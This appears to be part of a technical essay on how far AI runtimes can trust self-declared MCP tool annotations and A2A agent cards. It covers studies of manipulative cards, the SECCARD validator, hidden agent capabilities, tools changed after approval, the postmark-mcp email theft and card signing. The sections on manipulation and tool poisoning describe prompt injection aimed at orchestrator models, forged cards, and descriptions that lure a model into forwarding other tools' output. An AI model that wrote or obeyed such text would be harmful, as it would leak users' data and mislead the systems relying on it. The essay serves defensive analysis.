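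A dishonest publisher can overstate what an agent does by using phrases with no definite meaning, such as "finds the best fares". It can also hide a skill by leaving it off the card. In that case the card fails the test of having an accountable checker, because nobody has compared it with the agent, and the test of whether failure would be noticed, because the orchestrator can't see how the agent works.

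A forger can also publish a card that doesn't describe the component the system actually calls. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a forged card on a domain whose name resembles a genuine one. An orchestrator that trusts the card sends its tasks, including any confidential details, to the attacker's server. The paper is an early threat analysis and doesn't measure how often orchestrators would trust such a card.

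Publishers of MCP tools can compete for calls in much the same way, because the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes exaggerated descriptions that make a model more likely to choose a tool, and close imitations of legitimate tools. In another attack, the publisher writes a description that persuades the model to send the tool every other tool's output, supposedly for a security check. In the customer-records assistant, the publisher of such a tool would receive every address that `find_customer` returns. The publisher could mark the tool read-only without clearly violating MCP's definition of the term.

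### What 36.1 million domains contained

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched the public internet for agent cards and judged how many were manipulative. They probed 36.1 million registered domains from an index by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search could not reach cards that companies keep on internal networks.

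Two annotators read all 310 cards independently and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300. Their ten disagreements were all over whether a card was benign or suspicious, and they settled these by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious, so 9 per cent of the cards were suspicious or malicious.

The publisher of one real card, for a cryptocurrency agent, had added a sentence asking for the agent to be the top recommendation in its field. The sentence appeared among ordinary advertising claims about accuracy and features. The team didn't test whether any orchestrator followed the request.

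The 9 per cent figure could overstate or understate dishonesty. The team counts unsupported performance figures and phrases such as "industry-leading" as a form of manipulation, so some of the suspicious cards may contain little more than advertising. But the annotators judged the text without calling the agents, so they would have labelled a modest, plausible card benign even if everything in it was false.

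### Ten kinds of manipulation

The team derived ten kinds of manipulation, in three groups, from these cards and earlier research on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text contains instructions that a model may follow.

| Group | Kind | What the publisher does |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Writes instructions to the orchestrator's model into the card |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated claims and comparisons to be chosen over others |
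| | Evaluator manipulation | Writes instructions to an automated reviewer to pass the card |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that seem harmless singly but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as payments on a weather agent |
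| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | Buries the manipulation in harmless text |
| | URL pivot | Gives an address that leads somewhere other than it appears to |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves information missing, contradictory or vague |

Most of these leave traces that a careful reader could find in the card. Skill deception may leave none, because the deception is a mismatch between the card and the agent. It also matters most for a certificate, because the guarantee would depend on the false claim. The team expects eight of the ten to work without adaptation in MCP tool definitions as well.

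An attacker can cheaply register a new domain and publish a manipulative card there. An attacker who breaks into a trusted organisation's website can replace its card, and any orchestrator that lists the organisation as an approved provider will then trust the replacement.

### A validator that reads the card

The team also built SECCARD, a validator that inspects a card before the orchestrator uses it. SECCARD first checks that the card has the eight required fields. It then applies fixed rules to detect instructions, superlatives, invisible characters, suspicious addresses, very long descriptions and skills whose wording has little in common with the rest of the card. Each finding adds points, and SECCARD labels the card suspicious at 3 points and malicious at 8.

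Alongside the rules, a separate language model judges what the text means. The model has no tools or memory, so an instruction in the card can at worst cause a wrong verdict. It receives at most 6 kilobytes of the card, which covers more than 95 per cent of the real cards in full. On a longer card, a publisher could place a manipulation beyond the cut-off, where only the fixed rules could catch it.

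The team tested nine models as judges, without the other parts of SECCARD. For the main test, it took 60 benign cards from the internet and made ten altered copies of each, one for every kind of manipulation. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0 per cent of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the originals. For a broader test, the team had another model write 260 manipulative cards that varied in subtlety and subject. The judges caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent of these.

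| Judge | Altered real cards caught | Synthetic cards caught | Benign real cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 86.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.2% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
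| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

The last column covers all 282 benign cards and is a better guide to false alarms than the 1.7 per cent, which is one card out of 60. Every judge wrongly flagged a smaller share of the 60 originals than of the full set, even though the team chose the 60 at random. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 5.0 per cent of the 60 and 25.9 per cent of the full set, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The 60 cards seem to have been unusually easy, and the paper doesn't explain why.

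On the full set of real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and raised 14 false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms were false. A company could send the flagged cards to a person for review. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, it would catch all 28 but would also have to review nearly half of the harmless cards. The synthetic set contains no harmless cards, so a judge that called everything malicious would have scored 100 per cent on it.

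GPT-5.5 also caught 98 per cent of the altered cards with deceptive skills. It had only the text to judge, so it must have relied on signs in the wording. Suppose two notebook agents publish the same card, with the sentence "Searches notes and never deletes any", but only one of them keeps to this. A validator that reads only the card has to return the same verdict for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better model wouldn't help, because the difference between the agents isn't in its input. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that SECCARD doesn't verify whether an agent behaves as advertised.

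### Agents with hidden capabilities

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested what happens when an agent's card looks harmless but the agent does more than the card declares. They call this capability cloaking. If D is the set of capabilities on the card and A is the set that the agent actually has, the agent is cloaked when

A \ D ≠ ∅

which means that it has at least one capability missing from the card. The condition works in the same direction as the one for undeclared side effects in tool descriptions.

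The team adapted the A2A project's official sample software to travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent delegated work to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team then placed one cloaked agent among honest ones and gave the system ordinary tasks. The attack counted as successful if the system did not detect the cloaked agent, and it succeeded in every trial in all three domains.

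The 100 per cent success rate mostly reflects the sample software, which apparently had no means of comparing an agent's behaviour with its card. The loss in performance is more informative. The score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The team could measure these losses because it had also run the tasks without the cloaked agent. A company using an agent for the first time has no such baseline, so it might mistake the poor results for normal performance.

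In another experiment, several models each had to find the genuine card among eleven, ten of which were close imitations. On average, they failed in about 82 per cent of trials. Picking at random would fail in 91 per cent, so the models gained very little from reading the cards. A forger can copy everything on a genuine card, and an orchestrator that doesn't already know the genuine agent's address has little other evidence to identify it.

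According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) used manipulated cards in a controlled testbed to redirect orchestrators to an attacker's address. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious agent's card contained instructions aimed at the host's model. These experiments show that the attacks can work in the systems tested, but none involved real victims.

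### Changing a tool after approval

A publisher who expects a review can be honest until it is over and then change the tool. The publisher's statement then fails the test that it must describe the version now running. Once a person has approved a tool, the host may in practice never reconsider whether to keep relying on it. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) raises the same concern about A2A agents, which can also behave well until other systems depend on them.

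*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several ways to make the switch. The publisher can replace a tool's description after a security audit, move the server to another address, or add harmful code without changing how the tool looks from outside. The publisher can also make many small changes, none of which would raise an alarm by itself. Sometimes an attacker has tampered with a software library that the server uses, and the publisher is a victim too.

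*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the possibility of restoring an old version with a known weakness. A certificate that accepts any previously reviewed version would accept that one too.

*ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MCP gives clients no built-in way to detect that a publisher has changed a tool definition after approval, and that it doesn't require a log of tool calls. A server should send a notice when its tool list changes, but a dishonest publisher can leave it out. A host that compares saved lists will still miss new code behind an unchanged description.

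Changes are also too common to be good evidence of dishonesty. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) sorts changes to MCP servers into 18 patterns, many of which combine a new description with new or removed parameters. A company that treated every such update as an attack would soon have to stop using most of its tools. Bharti found that rechecking mainly the servers with many past changes was inadequate even for ordinary updates. It also wouldn't help against a publisher who deliberately avoids changes until the right moment to attack.

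Some routine updates extend what a tool can reach without prompting another review. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined 580 changes to MCP tools that were compatible with the previous version. It classified 84 of them, or 14.5 per cent, as adding or widening a sensitive argument. All 84 were on six servers, and two packages accounted for 62. One of these packages, which automates mobile devices, gained arguments for local file paths in 37 tools. A later review confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 more that the classifier had missed. These figures aren't evidence of bad intent, but a dishonest publisher could hide a similar extension among ordinary improvements.

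### The email tool that added a recipient

The public record contains far fewer real incidents than demonstrations, and no report seems to describe harm from a false `readOnlyHint` or a false agent card. Attackers may have little use for either because few hosts currently act on annotations and few domains publish cards. Victims may also have failed to notice the harm, since the false declaration that causes it can also hide it.

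In the best-documented case, a publisher changed a tool after people had started to trust it. In September 2025, someone published the npm package `postmark-mcp`, which let AI applications send emails through the email service Postmark. Postmark had nothing to do with it. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, the publisher had copied the code from a legitimate project that Postmark maintains on GitHub. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher.

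SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 weekly downloads of the package, though this is not a count of victims. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily work. It would have had only two days to do so, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. In those two days, the package would have met a certificate requirement of fifteen harmless versions.

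The publisher didn't need a false annotation. A tool that sends emails modifies something, only adds to it, has a further effect when repeated and interacts with the outside world. An honest publisher would therefore set `openWorldHint` to true and the other three fields to false, and all four values would still be correct for version 1.0.16. An approval dialog wouldn't have helped either, even if an employee had read the whole email and checked the address, because the server added the extra recipient only after it received the call.

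The package failed the test of the running version, since a review of version 1.0.15 would not have covered the code that later ran. It also failed the test of the component actually called, because users who thought they were installing Postmark's software got somebody else's. Koi could find the added line because outsiders can inspect npm packages. If the publisher had offered the same tool as a remote server, no outsider could have read that line.

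## How much should a runtime believe a declaration it cannot check?

When a tool runs on a remote server, the host has the publisher's declaration and usually nothing to compare it with. The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) argued about how much such a declaration is worth while they reviewed the original proposal for annotations, as Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) recount in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* on the MCP blog.

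### The dispute among MCP's designers

Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, thought the information in a tool annotation would be very useful if a client could trust it, but he wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". His doubt is reasonable, because information helps with a decision only if it can change that decision. Suppose the host asks for approval before running `merge_duplicates` when the tool has no annotation. If it still asks when an unknown publisher marks the tool read-only, the annotation has made no difference. If it doesn't ask, it has relied on a publisher it had no reason to trust.

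Basil Hosmer, who took part in the same discussion, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name in `title`. An employee may see that name in the approval dialog, so a dishonest publisher could title a deletion tool "Tidy up contacts" and get approval from someone who would have refused `delete_contacts`. Ignoring everything is also an easy rule to program, whereas a host that accepts untrusted hints for minor purposes has to keep them out of its important decisions in every later version of its code.

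As a compromise, the designers let each client decide how much weight to give a hint, so the same four fields can serve both a company with its own servers and a person who has just installed a stranger's. Hungerford and colleagues point out that a hint need not be perfectly reliable to be useful to a policy engine, a program that applies a company's rules to tool calls, because the engine can compare it with other signals. They disagree with Hosmer about `title`, where they think the worst result is a bad display name. They come close to his view on `readOnlyHint`, because skipping a dialog makes sense only if the host treats the hint as true.

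The compromise leaves open how much an uncertain hint should count. The Model Context Protocol's interest group for annotations still lists how annotations relate to trust and human approval as an open question.

### A calculation with illustrative numbers

A runtime can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to believe a declaration, but nobody has measured the probabilities it needs, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 10 per cent of the tools a company might connect are destructive. Suppose also that publishers declare 70 per cent of harmless tools read-only and leave the field out for the rest. Honest publishers of destructive tools mistakenly declare them read-only 5 per cent of the time, while dishonest publishers always declare them read-only. Let q be the share of destructive tools whose publishers are dishonest.

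The *likelihood ratio* compares how often harmless and destructive tools carry the declaration:

LR = 0.7 / (0.05 · (1 − q) + q)

If every publisher is honest, a harmless tool is 14 times as likely as a destructive one to carry the declaration. The declaration therefore raises the host's odds that the tool is harmless from 9 to 1 to 126 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 0.8 per cent that the tool is destructive.

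| Dishonest share q | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a tool declared read-only is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 3.7% |
| 68% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.7 | 13.7% |

If 20 per cent of publishers of destructive tools lie, the risk is almost five times as high as if none do. At 68 per cent the declaration carries no information, and above that it counts against the tool. If all of them lie, every destructive tool is declared read-only but only 70 per cent of harmless ones are, so the host should be more suspicious of a tool declared read-only than of one with no annotation.

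Something like this may have happened with website seals. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let the certified sites display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows that such a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman compared the seals with data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited websites, registered with a fresh email address on each form and counted the junk mail that followed. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the others. If only a small share of sites had the seal, its likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was about 0.45.

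TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before approval. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests did not exactly match TRUSTe's rules. A seal from an outside body is more than a self-declaration, although Edelman says TRUSTe relied heavily on user complaints and on sites' own statements about themselves. The seal of BBBOnline, a somewhat stricter competitor, had some positive value.

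### From one tool to twenty

Small chances add up over many tools. Suppose the assistant uses twenty tools declared read-only, all from honest publishers, and each has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being destructive. The chance that at least one is destructive is

1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 15 per cent

With 20 per cent dishonesty it is about 53 per cent.

Errors in these tools' annotations are unlikely to be independent, because wrong descriptions cluster by server and wrong annotations probably do too. For a given average error rate, clustering makes failures rarer and larger. In the extreme case, all twenty tools come from one server whose annotations are either all right or all wrong. The chance of any error is then only 0.8 per cent, but if there is one, all twenty tools are destructive.

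It also affects what a host should conclude from the first error it finds. Suppose q is 20 per cent and the company discovers that a tool declared read-only deletes records. Dishonest publishers account for 83 per cent (0.20 / 0.24) of the destructive tools declared read-only. If this publisher's other tools are as likely to be destructive as everybody else's, the chance that the next one declared read-only is destructive rises from 3.7 to about 12 per cent.

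Twenty correct annotations from one publisher are weaker evidence about publishers in general than twenty from different publishers. Yao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole repositories instead of single tools when they calculated their margins of error.

### When is cheap talk worth listening to?

So far q has been a fixed number, but it depends on what publishers can gain by lying. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly help or hurt the sender and the listener can't verify it. It can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an easy one and doesn't know how able its applicant Sally is. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco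 learns nothing from her claim to be able. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners ask why the speaker would want them to believe the claim.

A developer who writes a tool for his own employer's customer database gains nothing if the host deletes records without asking, so the company has little reason to suspect him of lying about what the tool does. A vendor who wants customers to see few confirmation dialogs prefers to declare `readOnlyHint: true` whether or not the tool deletes anything. Judging whether a server is "trusted", in the sense of MCP's rule, therefore partly means knowing what its publisher wants.

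Many cases lie in between. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still communicate, but only in broad categories. The following agent-card example adapts one from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose there are four equally common kinds of agent, suited to tasks of difficulty 0, 25, 50 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. Harder tasks pay more, so each publisher wants its agent to get a task about 19 points above the agent's level, but the agent would fail a task far beyond that and earn nothing.

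If the orchestrator believed exact claims, the weakest agent's publisher would falsely claim level 25. The resulting task would be 6 points from the difficulty the publisher wants, compared with 19 points for an honest claim. Limiting publishers to two vague claims, "simplest tasks only" and "harder tasks", can remove this reason to lie. The orchestrator gives every agent in the second group a task of difficulty 50, the group's average. That is 31 points above what the weakest agent's publisher wants, so the publisher does better by telling the truth.

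This kind of compromise isn't possible with `readOnlyHint` when a publisher always wants the host to skip the dialog. Wolitzky notes that such a game has no informative equilibrium, which means that whenever neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the host learns nothing from the hint.

Hosmer's policy corresponds to *babbling*, an equilibrium that every cheap-talk game has. If hosts ignore annotations, publishers have no reason to write them carefully, and hosts then have good reason to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin accept that babbling is logically consistent but call it absurd where both sides want the truth known. A company that ignored every annotation from its own internal servers would lose useful information.

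*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the theory to MCP tools and A2A agent cards. The paper is about whether agents can do what they advertise, but its argument also works for safety. If one wording earned more trust than another, publishers using the less trusted wording could switch freely and would do so until both wordings meant the same thing. Callers then have to treat good and bad publishers alike, and a publisher who spends money on quality gets nothing for it.

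A costly signal can separate honest publishers from dishonest ones if it costs the dishonest ones more. For example, if an honest publisher can pass a test for 1,000 euros, faking a pass costs 15,000, and customers' trust is worth 10,000, only the honest publisher takes the test. In Mittal's terms, the extra cost of sustaining a false claim must exceed the gain from it. In his simulation, false claims became rare exactly at that point, but he chose all the numbers, so the simulation only illustrates the model.

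Contrary to the theory, some publishers mark their tools destructive, although leaving the fields empty would be just as easy and no less favourable. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and at present few hosts reward a lie about annotations. If more hosts began to skip dialogs because of annotations, publishers could gain more by lying, so today's accuracy is a poor guide to q under such a policy. Edelman suggests that website seals changed in a similar way, with trustworthy companies certified first and less trustworthy ones then able to profit from the seal's reputation while users were slow to learn.

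### Warnings and reassurances

A host can avoid estimating q for some decisions by considering in which direction a declaration would change its precautions. Let B be the precautions it takes when there is no declaration. If a declaration m can only add precautions W(m), the host ends up with

B ∪ W(m) ⊇ B

whatever the publisher writes. A liar can withhold a warning, but the host then takes the precautions in B, as it would have done anyway. If declarations can also remove precautions, a liar can choose the one that removes the most. A warning that tightens controls is therefore safe to accept from anyone, whereas a reassurance that loosens them needs trust in the publisher.

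How reliable a declaration needs to be depends on the possible loss. Suppose a dialog costs five cents' worth of an employee's time and would prevent the loss. If a wrong call only means restoring a note from a backup, at a cost of one euro, the host should skip the dialog when the chance of a wrong call is below 5 per cent. A read-only declaration meets that limit in the first two rows of the table above. If a wrong call loses a customer record worth 500 euros, the limit falls to 0.01 per cent, and the chance of a wrong call is almost eighty times that even with perfectly honest publishers.

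MCP's own fields offer few useful warnings to a host that follows the defaults, because the defaults already assume the worst. Warnings could help more in hosts that start with no approval step, such as Cline and LibreChat. Yao and colleagues found that marking a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts they studied. If Cline asked for approval before running tools marked destructive, it would catch at least the estimated fifth of destructive tools that carry the mark and have no confirmation step of their own (range 6 to 44 per cent). No publisher could use this rule to remove a precaution. But most destructive tools are not marked, so B would still be inadequate for the company's guarantee.

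Warnings also tend to be more credible than claims of safety. Wolitzky observes that a sender known to exaggerate upwards can credibly admit to being the lowest type. A publisher who falsely calls its tool destructive mostly drives away its own customers. This reasoning doesn't cover warnings about other publishers' tools, which a competitor could use to get a rival blocked. MCP avoids this problem because publishers annotate only their own tools.

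What counts as tightening depends on the guarantee. Requiring approval protects customer records, but it delays a tool that locks a stolen account, which gives the thief more time. A certificate that covers both has to specify the cautious action for each tool.

### Would tired users be safer with fewer dialogs?

A host that accepts warnings from any source but reassurances from only a few will show many dialogs. Even the rule that Yao and colleagues evaluated, which accepts every reassurance, would greatly increase the number of dialogs for harmless tools. If employees stop reading the dialogs, the added caution may not protect anyone.

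The illustrative numbers can test this objection. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 calls, one to each of 1,000 tools, of which 100 are destructive. If the host always asks, the employee sees 1,000 dialogs and, being tired, approves 20 of the destructive calls without thinking. If the host believes read-only declarations and all publishers are honest, the employee sees only 365 dialogs, and five destructive calls skip the dialog. If the employee, now less tired, approves only a tenth of the other 95 without thinking, about 15 destructive calls go ahead unconsidered, compared with 20 when the host always asks.

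If 20 per cent of destructive tools have dishonest publishers, 24 destructive calls skip the dialog and the total rises to about 32, so the host would do better to keep asking. The benefit of fewer dialogs already disappears at about 6 per cent. The objection is therefore a good reason to believe declarations from a company's own servers, but a much weaker reason to believe those from unknown publishers.

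### Reputation and liability

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of communication assume either that senders can't lie or that they can lie without direct cost. The paper treats these assumptions as the ends of a continuum, and a vendor with a contract and a well-known name is somewhere in between. If a false annotation would bring the vendor 10,000 euros in extra sales and exposure would cost it 200,000, lying is unprofitable when the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent.

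An attacker with a newly registered domain has almost nothing to lose, so no realistic chance of exposure would deter them from making a false declaration. Exposure may also be unlikely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers trust between agents, notes that it can be hard to tell which agent leaked private data, and that reputation reacts slowly and often favours established providers.

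A good record can be part of the deception. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` released fifteen harmless versions before the one that copied emails. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The paper describes a system that imposes spending caps and mandatory oversight on agents with a low reputation and lets those with a high one work with little intervention. An inflated reputation would loosen controls there just as a false `readOnlyHint` does. A publisher may also stay honest for years because honesty is profitable, then turn dishonest when a customer connects a database worth more than the publisher's reputation.

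The threat of penalties does even less to prevent mistakes. The developer of `merge_duplicates` gained nothing by copying the wrong annotation, so liability could at most have made him check his work more carefully. In the illustrative calculation, a penalty that stopped every lie would still leave honest publishers' 5 per cent error rate and the resulting 15 per cent chance that at least one of twenty tools is destructive.

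## What do signatures, registries and reviews add?

A host can't tell from an annotation or an agent card whether its publisher is honest, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. A signature on an agent card can show who wrote the card. Registries, directories and auditors check other things, from the publisher's name to the tool's code.

### Signing an agent card

Agent cards have had a field for signatures since version 0.3 of A2A, and version 1.0 fixed how to produce and check them, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. Suppose a firm called Example Notes publishes a notebook agent whose card includes these fields:

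```json
{
  "name": "Notebook agent",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "description": "Searches notes and never deletes any."
}
```

A digital signature covers exact bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or a different order of fields. The firm therefore starts by putting the card into a canonical form. The standard RFC 8785 sorts the fields, fixes how to write numbers and text, and removes unnecessary spaces:

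```
{"description":"Searches notes and never deletes any.","name":"Notebook agent","version":"1.2.0"}
```

According to a comment in the code of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, which connects agents to A2A, common Rust and Python libraries order fields differently. Without a canonical form, a correct signature made in one language could therefore fail verification in the other.

The firm leaves out the `signatures` field, since a signature can't cover itself. Under the detailed rules in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a required field stays in even if it is empty, and some optional fields stay in if the publisher set them explicitly. But the numbered steps for signing and verifying omit these exceptions and call only for removing properties with default values. A developer who followed those steps literally might drop `"streaming": false`, get different bytes from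 the ones that were signed, and reject a validly signed card.

The signature itself follows the standard RFC 7515, JSON Web Signature. The firm writes a short header with the algorithm and an identifier for its key, called `kid`. It then encodes the header and the card as plain text, joins them with a dot and signs the result:

```
signature = Sign(private key, BASE64URL(header) + "." + BASE64URL(canonical card))
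```

Only the firm has the private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A caller finds the public key, puts the received card into canonical form and runs the check. If somebody has changed the description or the agent's address in transit, the bytes differ from those the firm signed and the check fails.

The specification leaves several of these steps to choice. MAY means that a step is optional, and SHOULD means that it is recommended.

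| Step | Level in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| The publisher signs the card | MAY |
| A publisher who signs uses the canonical form | MUST |
| The header identifies the key (`kid`) | MUST |
| The header gives a web address for the public key (`jku`) | MAY |
| The caller verifies a signature before trusting the card | SHOULD |
| The caller fetches keys over a secure channel | SHOULD |
| The caller keeps its own store of trusted keys | MAY |
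| The caller refuses expired or revoked keys | MUST |

An agent can therefore comply with A2A without signing anything. AG2, a framework for building agents, leaves both signing and verification off by default, according to its *Card Signing*. Once a developer supplies a verifier, AG2 rejects every unsigned card, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature.

### Whose key is it?

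A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the card. Whether that holder is Example Notes depends on where the caller got the public key.

If the caller accepts any key address in the header, a forger can copy the card, replace the agent's address, sign the copy with a new key and point the header to that key. The copy then passes the signature check. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks uses the term "shadowing" for this kind of imitation, in which only the address changes.

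The specification presents signatures as a way to verify that a card comes from the claimed provider, but none of its verification steps compares the key with the card's `provider` field. In its sample card, the agent and the key share one domain, and the provider's website is on another. These domains are only placeholders, but a caller who followed the steps would accept such a card without learning how the two domains are related.

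A caller can close this gap by deciding in advance which keys to accept. The developer gives AG2's verifier a function that receives the `kid` and `jku` values and returns the key to use. In AG2's example, the function ignores both values and returns one public key that the developer already has. This works for a known partner, but an orchestrator that has just discovered an agent has no such key, so somebody must get one through another channel and confirm whose it is. Ghumare advises callers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

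A caller can check the provider's signature on an agent card even after a registry has stored the card and passed it on, whereas HTTPS identifies only the server that delivers the card. The check requires the registry to pass on the whole card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines a trimmed version with five fields and no signatures, so a caller who receives only that version can't verify the provider's signature.

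### A genuine signature on a false sentence

If the caller has the right key and the check succeeds, the signature shows that Example Notes signed the sentence "Searches notes and never deletes any" and that nobody has altered it since. The signature remains valid even if the agent deletes every note older than two years. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims or instructions aimed at the orchestrator's model.

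The signature is more useful after something has gone wrong. A customer who has lost notes can show that Example Notes made the claim, and the firm can't easily blame a forger. But an attacker with no reputation to lose can create a key and sign a card as easily as anyone else.

A signature doesn't show that anyone at the firm has read the card. AG2, for example, lets a server rewrite its card for each request and signs the new version automatically.

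### Stolen keys, old cards and new software

A thief with Example Notes's private key can sign a card that sends tasks to any address. The specification forbids callers to use revoked keys, but its section on signing gives no procedure for checking whether a publisher has revoked a key. If Example Notes removes the key from its website, callers that fetch the key each time will stop accepting it, but callers with a stored copy won't. A card may carry signatures from both an old and a new key so that a publisher can switch gradually. AG2 accepts the card if either signature is valid, so a thief with the old key can still sign cards that some callers will accept until every caller has stopped trusting that key.

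AG2 recommends keeping the signing key outside the process that serves the card, for example in a key management service. An intruder who took over the server might still get the service to sign a card, but couldn't steal the key.

Some internet standards print example signing keys, including the private halves, so anyone can sign with them. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which documents automated checks of agent cards, includes a test for keys copied from these examples.

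Even if the signing key is safe, an attacker can replay an old card. None of the card's fourteen top-level fields holds a date, and the signature header doesn't require one. Suppose version 1.1.0 of the card gave the address of a server that Example Notes has since abandoned, and an attacker has taken over that address. If the orchestrator gets the old card from a registry with an outdated copy, the signature is still genuine, so the orchestrator sends its tasks to the attacker. The orchestrator could refuse any card with a lower version number than one it has already seen, but this doesn't help if it has never seen a card from Example Notes before.

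Honest publishers can also leave callers with an old card. The specification recommends that servers give each card a tag, derived from its version number or a hash of its content, so that callers can check whether a stored copy is current. If the tag comes from the version number and Example Notes edits the description without changing that number, the server will report the old copy as current.

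The signature also doesn't cover the agent's software, so it still matches the card after Example Notes installs a new release that deletes duplicate notes.

*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) would address some of these problems. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under the proposal, a registry issues and signs the card, with issue and expiry dates. The example card is valid for a year. The card also contains a public key, and the agent proves during a call that it holds the matching private key, so an impostor gains little from copying the card.

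The draft's main purpose is privacy. The registry signs hashes of parts of the card, such as the skills, and the agent reveals a part only where needed. A caller that sees no skill list therefore can't conclude that the agent lacks a dangerous skill. The agent lists its own skills when it registers, so the registry's signature doesn't by itself mean that anyone has tested them. The draft is a work in progress, and the version of 28 February 2026 expired on 1 September.

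### What makes a tool server "trusted"?

A tool annotation has no signature field, and MCP leaves each host to decide which servers to trust. A company might base that decision on any of the following:

| Basis | Who checks | What they check | Which version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs both host and server | Its own engineers | Anything, including the code | Every release, if the company requires it |
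| Listing in the official MCP registry | The registry's software | Control of the name and package | No tool definitions at all |
| Review for OpenAI's plugin directory | OpenAI | The publisher's identity and three annotations | The version submitted |
| Independent code audit | An outside auditor | Whether the code fits the annotations | The version audited |

A company that runs both the client and the server can read the server's code and review the annotations in every release. A developer could still copy the annotation from `find_customer` to `merge_duplicates`, but a colleague reviewing the change would see the deletion and the read-only label together. Owning the server doesn't by itself provide this check, because an internal server may be several years old or may just pass calls to a package that a stranger wrote.

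The official MCP registry ties each server's name to an account or a domain. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can use names that begin with `io.github.alice`, while a publisher who wants a name based on a company's domain must prove control of that domain. For npm packages, the registry also checks that the package contains the listed server name.

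These checks would have helped somewhat against `postmark-mcp`, the email package that copied users' messages to its publisher. The publisher could have listed it under a personal GitHub name but not under Postmark's domain, and a careful user might have noticed the difference. But the checks would not have caught the added line of code that copied the messages. Model Context Protocol leaves security scanning of server code to others, and the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* warns that "consumers should assume minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers. Since the registry doesn't store tool definitions, it can't check whether an annotation is true.

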